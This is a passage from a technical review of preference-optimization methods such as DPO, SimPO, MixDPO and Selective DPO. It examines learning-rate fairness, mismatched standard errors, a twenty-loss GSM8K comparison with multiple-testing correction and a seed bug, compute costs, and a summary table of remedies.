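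Learning rates also affect the comparison. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Pang and colleagues trained every method at $8\times10^{-7}$, the best rate Gao and colleagues had found for Selective DPO, but the best rate for SimPO in that earlier search was ten times higher. Gao and colleagues ran label smoothing with an assumed error rate of 40%. By the label smoothing formula, training at that setting stops widening the margin at about 0.4, even if every label is correct.

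The fairest comparison in the MixDPO paper uses Argilla-7k, where Pang and colleagues tried the same five learning rates for each method. MixDPO still had the highest length-controlled win rate, at 9.23%, followed by SimPO (7.07%), Selective DPO (3.59%) and DPO (2.90%). This supports MixDPO, though choosing each method's best learning rate on the test prompts inflates all four scores.

Two of the paper's 16 published standard errors also don't match their win rates. When a judge's verdicts are nearly all-or-nothing, the standard error can be calculated from the ordinary win rate and the number of prompts. This calculation reproduces every published error except those for MixDPO and Selective DPO on LLaMA, the two methods with the highest ordinary win rates. MixDPO's win rate of 36.65% should have an error of about 1.7 points, but the table gives 0.92, which would fit a win rate of about 7%.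 Selective DPO's error is larger than its win rate allows on 805 prompts. The win rates and errors in those two rows may come from different runs.

### Twenty losses on one maths test

A test with an answer key avoids the problem of choosing a judge. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO and 19 other losses, using five runs for each. The pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems. These are some of the scores on the GSM8K test:

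| Loss | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO (SFT combined with a preference term) | 53.89% | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36% | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16% | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.43% | +1.67 | 0.22 |
| Robust DPO | 50.89% | +1.12 | 0.44 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 50.72% | +0.96 | 0.49 |
| DPO | 49.76% | | |
| SimPO | 38.23% | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

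With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance. Li therefore divides the threshold by 19, which lowers it to 0.0026. None of the variants was significantly better than DPO by this standard, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

The variants may still have an effect. Scores vary so much between runs that a loss function would need to beat DPO by more than 5 points to pass the corrected threshold, so the experiment could easily miss a real gain of 3 or 4 points.

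The variation is hard to interpret. A bug fed the training data in the same order regardless of the random seed, and for 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with the same training loss. Their reported accuracies still differ, which should not happen if the trained models are identical. After fixing the bug, Li reran five of the methods with three seeds. IPO then scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, with standard deviations of only 0.2 and 0.6, so the claim that "no variant beats DPO" may be too strong.

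ORPO, DPOP, Cal-DPO and CPO all support the chosen response directly. All four had higher average scores than DPO here but lower length-controlled win rates than DPO in the MixDPO paper. The quality of the texts they support may explain the difference. In Li's experiments, SFT on correct GSM8K solutions beat DPO by about 5 points, whereas SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses sharply lowered the win rate.

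Li used default settings without tuning each loss, and SimPO's defaults look unusual. To reach the target margin, the chosen response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected one's by 5, compared with 0.8 in the settings that Gao and colleagues used. Rankings also changed with model size. With 7 billion parameters and LoRA training, SimPO scored highest at 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9%, partly because it followed the answer format more reliably.

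None of the six methods Li tested for side effects at 1.5 billion parameters noticeably reduced performance outside maths. The average score over ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande was 59.30% before training and 59.24% after DPO, and no method moved it by more than 0.3 points. Answers one model writes to the same problem probably share many steps, so this is some evidence against a broad loss of capability from training on pairs of similar responses. However, Li did not measure how similar the responses were.

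### What the remedies cost

In Pang and colleagues' timings, CHES scoring adds 50 minutes to a 40-minute DPO run on UltraFeedback. Filtering by validation loss adds about 140 minutes, including training the six models. Ratings require no extra work only if the dataset already has them. For LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Pang and colleagues had to get new ratings from GPT-4o-mini.

An SFT term adds almost no computation, because DPO already calculates the chosen response's log-probability. But its strength has to be chosen, and the search by Razin and colleagues took nine training runs per model. Even a search over five learning rates would take 200 minutes at the speed above, longer than any of the scoring steps.

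### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Target | Best evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label correction (PLC-DPO, RW-DPO) | Training towards the worse response | Win rates held steady with 30% of labels swapped | General capabilities |
| Dropping pairs that a reward model ranks in reverse | Wrong labels | Higher average over 14 capability tests in all ten comparisons | A random filter of the same size |
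| CHES filter | Gradient entanglement | Higher refusal rates in the experiment by Razin and colleagues | General capabilities; a random subset of the same size |
| Selective DPO | Pairs too difficult for the model | Higher win rates in the paper by Gao and colleagues, but not consistently in the one by Pang and colleagues | Models above 14 billion parameters |
| SFT term | Falling probability of chosen responses | Prevented the drop in refusals; restored accuracy on two maths tests in *ChainPrune* | Its effect on the 30-point loss that Yuan found, since every run included the term |
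| DPOP and Cal-DPO | Falling probability of chosen responses | Higher average GSM8K scores in the study by Li, but not significantly | Capability effects in larger models with tuned settings |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | Squeezing effect | Chosen responses gained probability in all eight model and dataset combinations | Standard capability tests |
| MixDPO | Entanglement and squeezing in the closest pairs | Highest length-controlled win rates in its own paper; no GSM8K loss on Mistral | Repeated runs; probabilities of chosen responses |
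| ComPO | Gradient entanglement | Small win-rate gains from 100 close pairs | General capabilities |
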